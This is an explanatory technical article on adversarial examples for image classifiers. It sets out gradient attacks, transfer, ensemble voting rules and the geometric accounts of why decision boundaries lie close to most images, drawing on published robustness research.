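# Adversarial examples as points near decision boundaries, and whether ensembles of independent models resist them

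## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the attacks made on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker changes its pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect in deep neural networks since 2013, and even the best-defended image classifiers are still vulnerable to it.

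A common account holds that adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes. Every classifier makes mistakes, and some of them lie very close, in the space of all possible images, to images it classifies correctly. An attacker only has to find one of these nearby mistakes. If this account is right, separately trained models might make different mistakes, so a committee of models, or a rule that they must agree, might be much harder to fool. Researchers dispute both the account and the remedy, and most of the dispute depends on some simple geometry.

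### Images as points

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, cat, ship and truck. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers, in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube in that space, and most of them look like static.

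A classifier *f* assigns a label to every point of the cube, static included. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and answering with the highest. It thereby divides the cube into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes from one class to another. The margin of an image *x* is its distance to the nearest boundary:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}$$

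Here the perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one per colour value, and the double bars mean its size. The classifier's error set is all the inputs it gets wrong.

The size of a perturbation can be measured in several ways. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses L∞ with a perturbation budget ε of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight steps. If all 3,072 values move the full eight steps, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. By comparison, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give 512 as the expected squared distance between two random points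 in the cube of possible images, which is a distance of roughly 22.6.

Suppose now that the classifier gives *x* its correct label *c*. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial example for *x* if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

In other words, an attacker can succeed on *x* exactly when its margin is no larger than the budget.

This definition assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter the correct label. At 8/255 that is usually true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a small study in which people were shown the attacked images that fooled the paper's best model. It estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Some of the errors a benchmark counts against a model are therefore on images whose original label is no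 longer correct.

### How a gradient finds one

Training a network means computing a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong, and using its gradient with respect to the network's weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the image so that the loss rises.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the single-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

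$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where θ stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss. For each colour value the gradient gives the direction that would raise the loss. FGSM ignores the steepness and moves every value by the whole budget in that direction, which would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. It costs one gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 (large, but people can still read the digits) gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

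Real losses curve, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave an empirical reason to trust it. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

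Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images instead of clean ones. Their CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points.

### The discovery of 2013 and 2014

Neither method existed when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect in deep networks. They searched for the image closest to *x* that the network would give a wrong label *l* of the attacker's choosing. This meant finding the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *l*, with every pixel still in its legal range. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated a solution with L-BFGS,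 a general-purpose optimiser. They found adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. In their printed examples for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the network labels every altered picture "ostrich", although the changes are hard to see.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, about half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise heavy enough to make them barely readable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

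Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that the same altered inputs fooled other networks, an effect now called transfer. To test how far it went, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two separate halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. They then made adversarial versions of the test images on one of the first two networks (the source) and fed them to the other two networks (the targets).

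| Altered test images | Errors of the target trained on the same half | Errors of the target trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change to the source | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial change enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of that larger size | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is weak evidence, since noise already produces 2.4%. But the smallest adversarial examples sit at the source model's boundary, so a slight difference in the second model's boundary is enough to stop them from fooling it. Extending the change somewhat in the same direction gives 43% errors against 2.7%, which is hard to attribute to chance. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues treated transfer across architectures and training sets as the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples, and proposed that the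 near-linear behaviour of networks causes it.

Szegedy and colleagues instead described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, but that lie close to virtually every test image, just as every real number has a rational number close to it. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how common the pockets were.

### The boundary account and its two claims

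Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) took the opposite view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that adversarial examples and the unsurprising mistakes image classifiers make on randomly corrupted pictures are two manifestations of one phenomenon. This is the clearest form of the boundary account, in which adversarial examples are ordinary misclassified inputs that lie close to correctly classified ones.

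The account contains two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is that most correctly classified images have a margin smaller than the attack budget. This is hardly in doubt for normally trained networks, because strong attacks at 8/255 succeed on essentially every CIFAR-10 test image. (Why boundaries run so close to most images is a separate question, on which there are several mathematical arguments.) The second claim is that adversarial examples are ordinary errors, which differ from the mistakes a network makes on noisy images only in being close to a correctly classified image.

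A drawing by Mądry and colleagues shows a case in which both claims hold. A straight line separates two groups of points without error. A square around each point contains every change the attacker may make. The line cuts through some of the squares, and the corners on the wrong side of it are adversarial examples. They differ from the rest of the square only in which side of the line they are on. A boundary that bends around every square would remove them, but the model would have to learn a much more complicated boundary.

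Errors can be near an image without being ordinary. The pockets that Szegedy and colleagues describe are near every image and yet peculiar. So are errors that arise because a network relies on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on real data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Salvatore and colleagues list this reliance among several rival explanations. The boundary account seems weakest on transfer. A second network, trained on other images, will err at the same points only if the two networks' boundaries run in nearly the same places, and the account does not explain why they would.

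### Attackers and robust accuracy

How well a network resists attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the network or build adversarial examples on another network and rely on transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a white-box attack using seven steps of PGD. When the same seven steps were computed on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%, and when they were computed on a copy with only normal training, it was 86.0%.

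An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Many defences make standard attacks fail without moving the decision boundary away from the image, and an attacker who understands how such a defence works can often get around it. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, say that researchers nearly always find an adaptive attack that breaks a promising defence.

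Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Nobody can search an entire 3,072-dimensional box, so in practice researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, every such figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

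The usual attack for this purpose is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three white-box and one black-box. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs it on defended models but ranks them by their "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure when an adaptive attack has reduced accuracy further. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the top entry in 2026 is the largest model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A normally trained network on the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot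 See* (November 2026) still uses the 8/255 budget and AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record, a raw AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a model that adds an operation to the Bartoldson network. When attackers replaced that operation with a smooth approximation to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. Other entries have lost more accuracy; one defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% once attackers added examples transferred from the network it builds on.

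Bartoldson and colleagues do not expect scale to close the gap. From the trend across their own models, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is about the same, because some of those images no longer match their labels.

### Three ways to combine models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer using a consensus rule. Jonas and Evans define three rules. Averaging takes the mean of the members' scores for each class and returns the class with the highest mean. Majority vote uses only each member's predicted class. It returns a class if more than half of the members predict it and rejects the input otherwise. Unanimity returns a class only if every member predicts it and rejects the input otherwise.

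The rules can disagree about a single picture. Suppose that three models receive an altered photograph of a cat and that only two classes are in play:

| Model | Score for cat | Score for dog | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.42 | |

Averaging gives "cat", because A's high score for "cat" outweighs the narrow margins for "dog" from B and C. Majority vote gives "dog", and unanimity rejects the picture. But averaging is not safer in general. If the two columns of scores were swapped, so that the attack succeeded by a wide margin on A and narrowly failed on B and C, averaging would give "dog" and majority vote would give "cat", the correct label.

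Jonas and Evans use the term joint vulnerability for the risk that one allowed input fools several models together. How many models the attacker must fool depends on how the ensemble combines their outputs. If it averages their scores, badly fooling one model may be enough. If three models decide by majority vote, the attacker must push two of them to the same wrong class, and if they must be unanimous, all three. Any input that defeats unanimity also defeats the other two rules, because if every model scores "dog" above "cat", the mean score for "dog" is also higher.

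Requiring unanimity makes an ensemble reject more inputs. An attacker who fools only one member cannot force a wrong answer but can force a rejection, which Jonas and Evans's definition counts as a success for the defence. That definition suits a cheque reader, which can pass a doubtful cheque to a clerk, better than it suits the camera of a moving car.

Jonas and Evans assume a white-box attacker who can inspect every member and knows the rule. Such an attacker may fool the ensemble even if its members rarely err together on ordinary inputs, by searching around each image for inputs on which they do.

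## Mathematical arguments for why a boundary lies close to most inputs

A network can withstand a great deal of random noise on a picture and still fail after a tiny adversarial change. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a single flat boundary is enough to produce both effects, so they don't by themselves show that attackers find an unusual kind of error. Ford and colleagues start from the case of a flat boundary.

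### Errors beyond a plane

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image *x*₀ correctly. Its boundary is a flat plane, and its error set *E* is the half-space on the other side of that plane from *x*₀. Noisy copies of *x*₀ are made by adding to each of its *n* colour values an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the share of these copies that land in *E*.

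Only the component of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this component is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the plane is at distance *d*, the component exceeds *d* with probability Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for *d* gives

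$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical distance to a noisy copy is σ√*n*, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. The classifier therefore classifies 99% of the copies correctly at a typical distance of 5.54, yet makes an error about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising.

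Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. An attacker puts the whole change in that direction.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved how poorly random testing detects such a boundary. If the plane is at distance ε and the tester picks points at random from a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance that a point falls beyond the plane is at most

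$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of five times the distance, that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. A developer who tested the image with random noise would almost certainly miss the nearby error.

### How well trained networks fit the formula

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula still holds. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one was the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. For most images,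 the error PGD found was close to the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors further away than the formula gives.

They also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. Each slice passes through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD, and the colour of each point shows the network's label. In the slices they highlight, the boundary is nearly straight and both errors lie in the same connected region. In one ImageNet slice, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 from the clean image to that class, and PGD found an error at 0.189. In a CIFAR-10 slice, the formula gives 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. They write that, at least in such a slice, nothing distinguishes the PGD error from the rest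 of the error set "apart from its proximity to the clean image".

Another of their slices shows the link between noise and attacks more concretely. They averaged many noisy copies of an image that a CIFAR-10 network had misclassified. Averaging cancels the differences between the copies and keeps what they share, which in the half-space picture is a shift towards the boundary. The noise had σ = 0.05 and a typical length of 2.8, but the average was only 0.33 from the clean image, and the network still misclassified it. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, and the formula gives 0.11 for the measured error rate of about 1.7%.

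A flat boundary fits less well elsewhere. For the same panda image, an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at a distance of 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Unless the network misclassified that many, the boundary must bend away from the image there.

Figures from Sutton and colleagues deviate in the opposite direction. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a simple gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then sampled 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change they had found. For the median pair of classes, the network misclassified 40.57% of the images under at least one of the 2,000 changes. If the boundary were flat and lay at the distance the attack found, their own bound would allow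 this for only about one image in 5,000. The attack may have missed the nearest errors, and a flat boundary would fit the 40.57% if those errors were typically about 40% closer than the attack found. At five times the adversarial length, the share fell to 2.57%, so random noise is still a very poor attack.

Comparisons with other kinds of noise partly support the idea that adversarial examples are ordinary errors. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes a network better at classifying images with random noise, and that training on noise gives some protection against attacks. Several published defences that only hid their gradients from attackers brought no improvement on noisy images. But under the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, so the connection does not hold for every kind of ordinary error.

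The link with noise also fails on MNIST. An adversarially trained network was more robust to small attacks than an ordinary network, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes and makes the boundary far from flat.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

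Part of the argument needs no flat boundary. The best-known isoperimetric inequality is about fences: of all plane figures with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Of all error sets that the noise hits with probability μ, the half-space is the one with the least probability in its immediate surroundings. Any other shape with the same error rate has at least as many noisy copies within a given distance of it. Ford and colleagues use the inequality in this form: if μ is below one half, then

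$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\leq\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality for a half-space.

The right-hand side is the same as in the half-space formula, but the left-hand side describes noisy copies, not the clean image. A classifier could err on exactly the points further than 5.71 from *x*₀. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, and the median copy, at a distance of 5.54, is only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. The clean image, however, has a margin of 5.71. No theorem rules out such a boundary, so the claim about clean images depends on the measurements, which show that real boundaries aren't shaped like this.

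Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD from every copy and compared the median distance to an error with the bound. The distance was close to the bound for all five networks they tested, so the networks could hardly have been more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors on them. Even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance could exceed 5.

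### Two concentric spheres

A theorem about clean inputs needs an exact description of where those inputs lie, which nobody has for photographs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, also titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*) therefore introduced a synthetic dataset. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point is on.

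They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so the altered point's correct label never changes. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

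Their theorem explains how an error rate too low to measure can go with errors so near. Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. Suppose that a classifier's errors on the inner sphere form a cap around one pole. Even if the cap covers only 1% of the surface, it has to reach almost to the equator, and so it comes close to most points. No other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average. For any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

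$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With *n* = 500, an error rate of 1.3% allows a mean distance of 0.1. A distance of 0.2 requires an error rate of about four in a million, and 0.3 requires one in 100 billion. The network with errors at 0.18 did slightly worse than this bound allows, because an ideal cap with an error rate of one in ten million would lie about 0.23 away.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate. This held for both a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters and a much simpler one whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, the simple network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million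 points, 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and the network had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

The full boundary account holds on the spheres dataset. On this dataset, the only way to move errors further from correctly classified points is to make fewer of them. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that adversarial examples are not a special class of error, because most errors, however they arise, lie close to some correctly classified point.

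The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the error rate is above zero. It doesn't show that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, because it applies to each classifier separately, and two networks with no errors in common could both satisfy it. But the theorem holds for any set of points, including the errors that two networks share. If the shared error rate is above zero, the theorem also limits how far a typical input can be from a point that a committee of the two would get wrong.

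### Many small changes that add up

The earliest mathematical account concerns the network's scores rather than its error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model that computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results, written **w**·**x**. If the attacker adds a perturbation **η**, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

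To raise a linear model's score as much as possible within an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the rise is about 96*m*, which can be enough to reverse the classification even though no value moves by more than 0.031. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be only about 1.7*m* for weights of equal size. The model's L∞ margin is the absolute value of its score, measured from the boundary, divided by *mn*. If the score and *m* stay fixed, the margin is therefore inversely proportional to *n*.

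The argument applies to neural networks only to the extent that they are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers design them that way because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When they moved an input along the attack direction, one network's scores changed almost linearly, and its wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored templates, still had an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST under the same attack, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

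The linear account is the only one of these to make a definite prediction about a second model. It holds that any sufficiently large perturbation pointing broadly along the gradient causes an error, so the errors fill wide regions. If adversarial examples instead occupied tiny pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, two networks would rarely share one. Goodfellow and colleagues further proposed that all networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier changes little when trained on different halves of a training set, so the directions that fool it should also be similar.

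To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and showed them to a linear (softmax) classifier and an RBF network. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap reflects the models' different error rates. Among digits that both models got wrong, the linear classifier agreed with the maxout network in 84.6% of cases and the RBF network in 54.3%. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would give 11% agreement. The linear classifier agreed more often, as the account predicts, but the RBF network's agreement was also far above chance. The RBF network matched the linear classifier's answers at a similar rate, 53.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network's behaviour also has a strong linear component. They claim to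 have explained a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought the linear account incomplete. Their main objection was that adding dimensions increases both the attacker's contribution **w**·**η** and the original score **w**·**x**, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by 51, and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them looked equally large. An enlarged digit contains no new detail, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when extra pixels carry extra information.

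High dimension and linearity together are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. In one linear problem with 10,000 dimensions, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change the classification, an attacker has to lighten a black right half toward white, and the resulting image really does look like a member of the other class, so it is not an adversarial example.

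They also noticed that the changes that fool a linear digit classifier are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the changes that fool deep networks look like faint static.

What is missing, in their view, is the direction in which the boundary runs. Consider two classes of images and the average image of each. The simplest sensible boundary is the plane halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line joining them. Now tilt this plane about the midpoint by an angle θ. If each average was at distance *D* from the original plane, its distance from the tilted plane is

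$$D\cos\theta$$

which approaches zero as θ approaches 90 degrees. Usually such a tilt would ruin the classifier. But suppose that the plane tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is almost always black. Then nearly every image stays on its own side.

Tanay and Griffin consider Gaussian data whose variance along the tilt direction is one millionth of its variance along the other direction. Tilting the plane from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data but reduces the distance *D* cos θ to about a sixth of its original value. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example with real data, in which a half-space placed along a direction of low variance contains only 0.01% of MNIST digits, yet its average distance from a digit is 0.084.

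Training might tilt the boundary by overfitting, that is, by fitting chance patterns in the training data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. A linear classifier that was allowed some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees. One that had to classify every training image correctly, including the noise, tilted by about 87 degrees, which put the boundary about 20 times closer to the averages. Faint, static-like changes of the kind that fool deep networks could then fool this classifier, although it was still linear. On real 3s and 7s, the tilt ranged from 4 to 83 degrees, depending on how strongly the training discouraged overfitting.

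Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks, through a curved equivalent of tilting, but they tested only linear classifiers. Their account assumes that the data vary little in some directions, and it implies that errors can lie arbitrarily close to inputs without any loss of accuracy. Because a tilted linear boundary is still flat, the half-space formula still gives its error rate under noise.

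Tanay and Griffin do not discuss transfer, which is harder to explain if the boundary tilts because of overfitting. If a boundary tilts to fit the quirks of its training images, the boundary of a network trained on other images should tilt differently. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found clear transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made this objection to explanations based on overfitting. A possible reply is that both boundaries could tilt along the same directions of low variance, since these belong to the data, but the argument gives no reason why they would tilt the same way.

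### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extends the idea to curved boundaries. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and they liken the boundary to a thin metal sheet. They argue that early in training the sheet moves quickly towards the manifold until the two almost coincide, because every correction pushes some part of the sheet in that direction. The sheet then more slowly develops shallow dimples, which pass just below images of one class, such as cats, and just above images of another, such as bowls of guacamole.

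In this picture, the short path from a cat to "guacamole" runs straight off the manifold and across the decision boundary, into a vast region of images that the network classifies as guacamole but that look nothing like it. This would explain why adversarial changes resemble static. The changes are small because the network's scores rise steeply in the direction off the manifold, which allows the boundary's dimples to stay shallow. The model gives no figure for the distance to the boundary.

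In two and three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues watched a boundary approach a line or plane of data and then form dimples. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. This distance fell within the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated, as their model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

Their main evidence is the direction of adversarial changes relative to the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, using 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10. They then divided the length of each adversarial change by the length of the part that ran along the manifold. They also ran attacks that had to stay on the manifold or move at right angles to it.

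| Dataset | Ratio expected for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial changes | Distance needed on the manifold (unrestricted attack = 1) | Distance needed off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

An attack on CIFAR-10 has to move an image six times as far if it stays on the manifold. A large increase is expected even for a random direction, because the manifold has only 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072, and almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues say that only a ratio above the ratio for a random direction indicates a preference for leaving the manifold. CIFAR-10 is slightly above that level, and the other two datasets are below it. The attack distances add little to the ratios, because if the scores are close to linear near an image, confining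 the attack to the manifold multiplies the distance by about the ratio in the third column. The measurements are about what one would expect if the boundary had no particular relation to the manifold.

The estimate of the manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed image was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times as far as the nearest adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. For the concentric spheres, the manifold is known exactly, and Gilmer and colleagues found many errors on it.

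Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of adversarial examples between networks the main open problem for their model. They hope that the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for every network, will help to explain it. If two networks' decision boundaries both stay close to the manifold, they are also close to each other. But a change that moves a cat image across one boundary will move it across the other only if both boundaries lie on the same side of the image. The training labels would ensure this near the training images, but elsewhere it depends on how each network generalises.

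Salvatore and colleagues look at the regions between boundaries instead. They argue that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has a far higher dimension than the set people would assign to it, and that the network's set fills so much of the space that images of other classes must lie near it. They too use a simplified model to support the inference from high dimension to small distance.

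### What proofs about simple models leave open

The sphere theorem would show that a decision boundary lies close to most photographs if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, presents the theorem as a statement about geometry rather than about any kind of classifier, and notes that real data may be closer to a structured manifold.

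Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST by constructing an artificial error set, a half-space placed along the direction in which digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to be at least five times further away at a similar error rate. Errors on the spheres were about as far away as they could be, but those on MNIST were not, so the MNIST errors must be close because of what the network learned.

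The result also depends on what counts as an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two definitions in this literature. The looser one counts any small change that alters the classifier's answer, while the stricter one also requires the new answer to be wrong. Under both definitions, there are proofs that the change per pixel can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, for suitably concentrated data. The proofs under the stricter definition assume that the classifier already makes some errors. Under the looser definition, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples, because a small change can move an input across the true border between two classes.

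A proof that some mechanism would put the boundary close to most inputs is not evidence that this mechanism operates in a trained network. A flat plane, a tilted plane and a dimpled sheet can all pass 0.2 from an image, so measuring that distance cannot distinguish them. The direction of the nearest error could, and it also matters for transfer, because a second network will make the same mistake only if its boundary lies in roughly the same direction. The error-rate arguments do not determine this direction, because μ fixes how far away a half-space is but not which way it faces. Finding the direction requires examining trained networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) does this by measuring how far the boundary lies from an image in many perpendicular directions at once.

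## Measurements of the boundaries of trained networks

The proofs that most images lie close to a boundary depend on assumptions that, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, are generally intractable to check for photographs. The alternative is to measure the boundaries of trained networks directly. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* examined subspaces around individual images and found that the distance to the boundary increased smoothly with the subspace's dimension, which gives no sign of a sharp break between a few dangerous directions and many safe ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it less curved. It also changed which classes lie near an image, and the neighbouring labels were then less informative about the image's content.

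### Finding the nearest boundary point

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin. If *x* + δ has a different label from *x*, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so the margin is at most ‖δ‖. The boundary may be nearer in a direction the attack did not cover, and a failed attack gives no bound on the margin.

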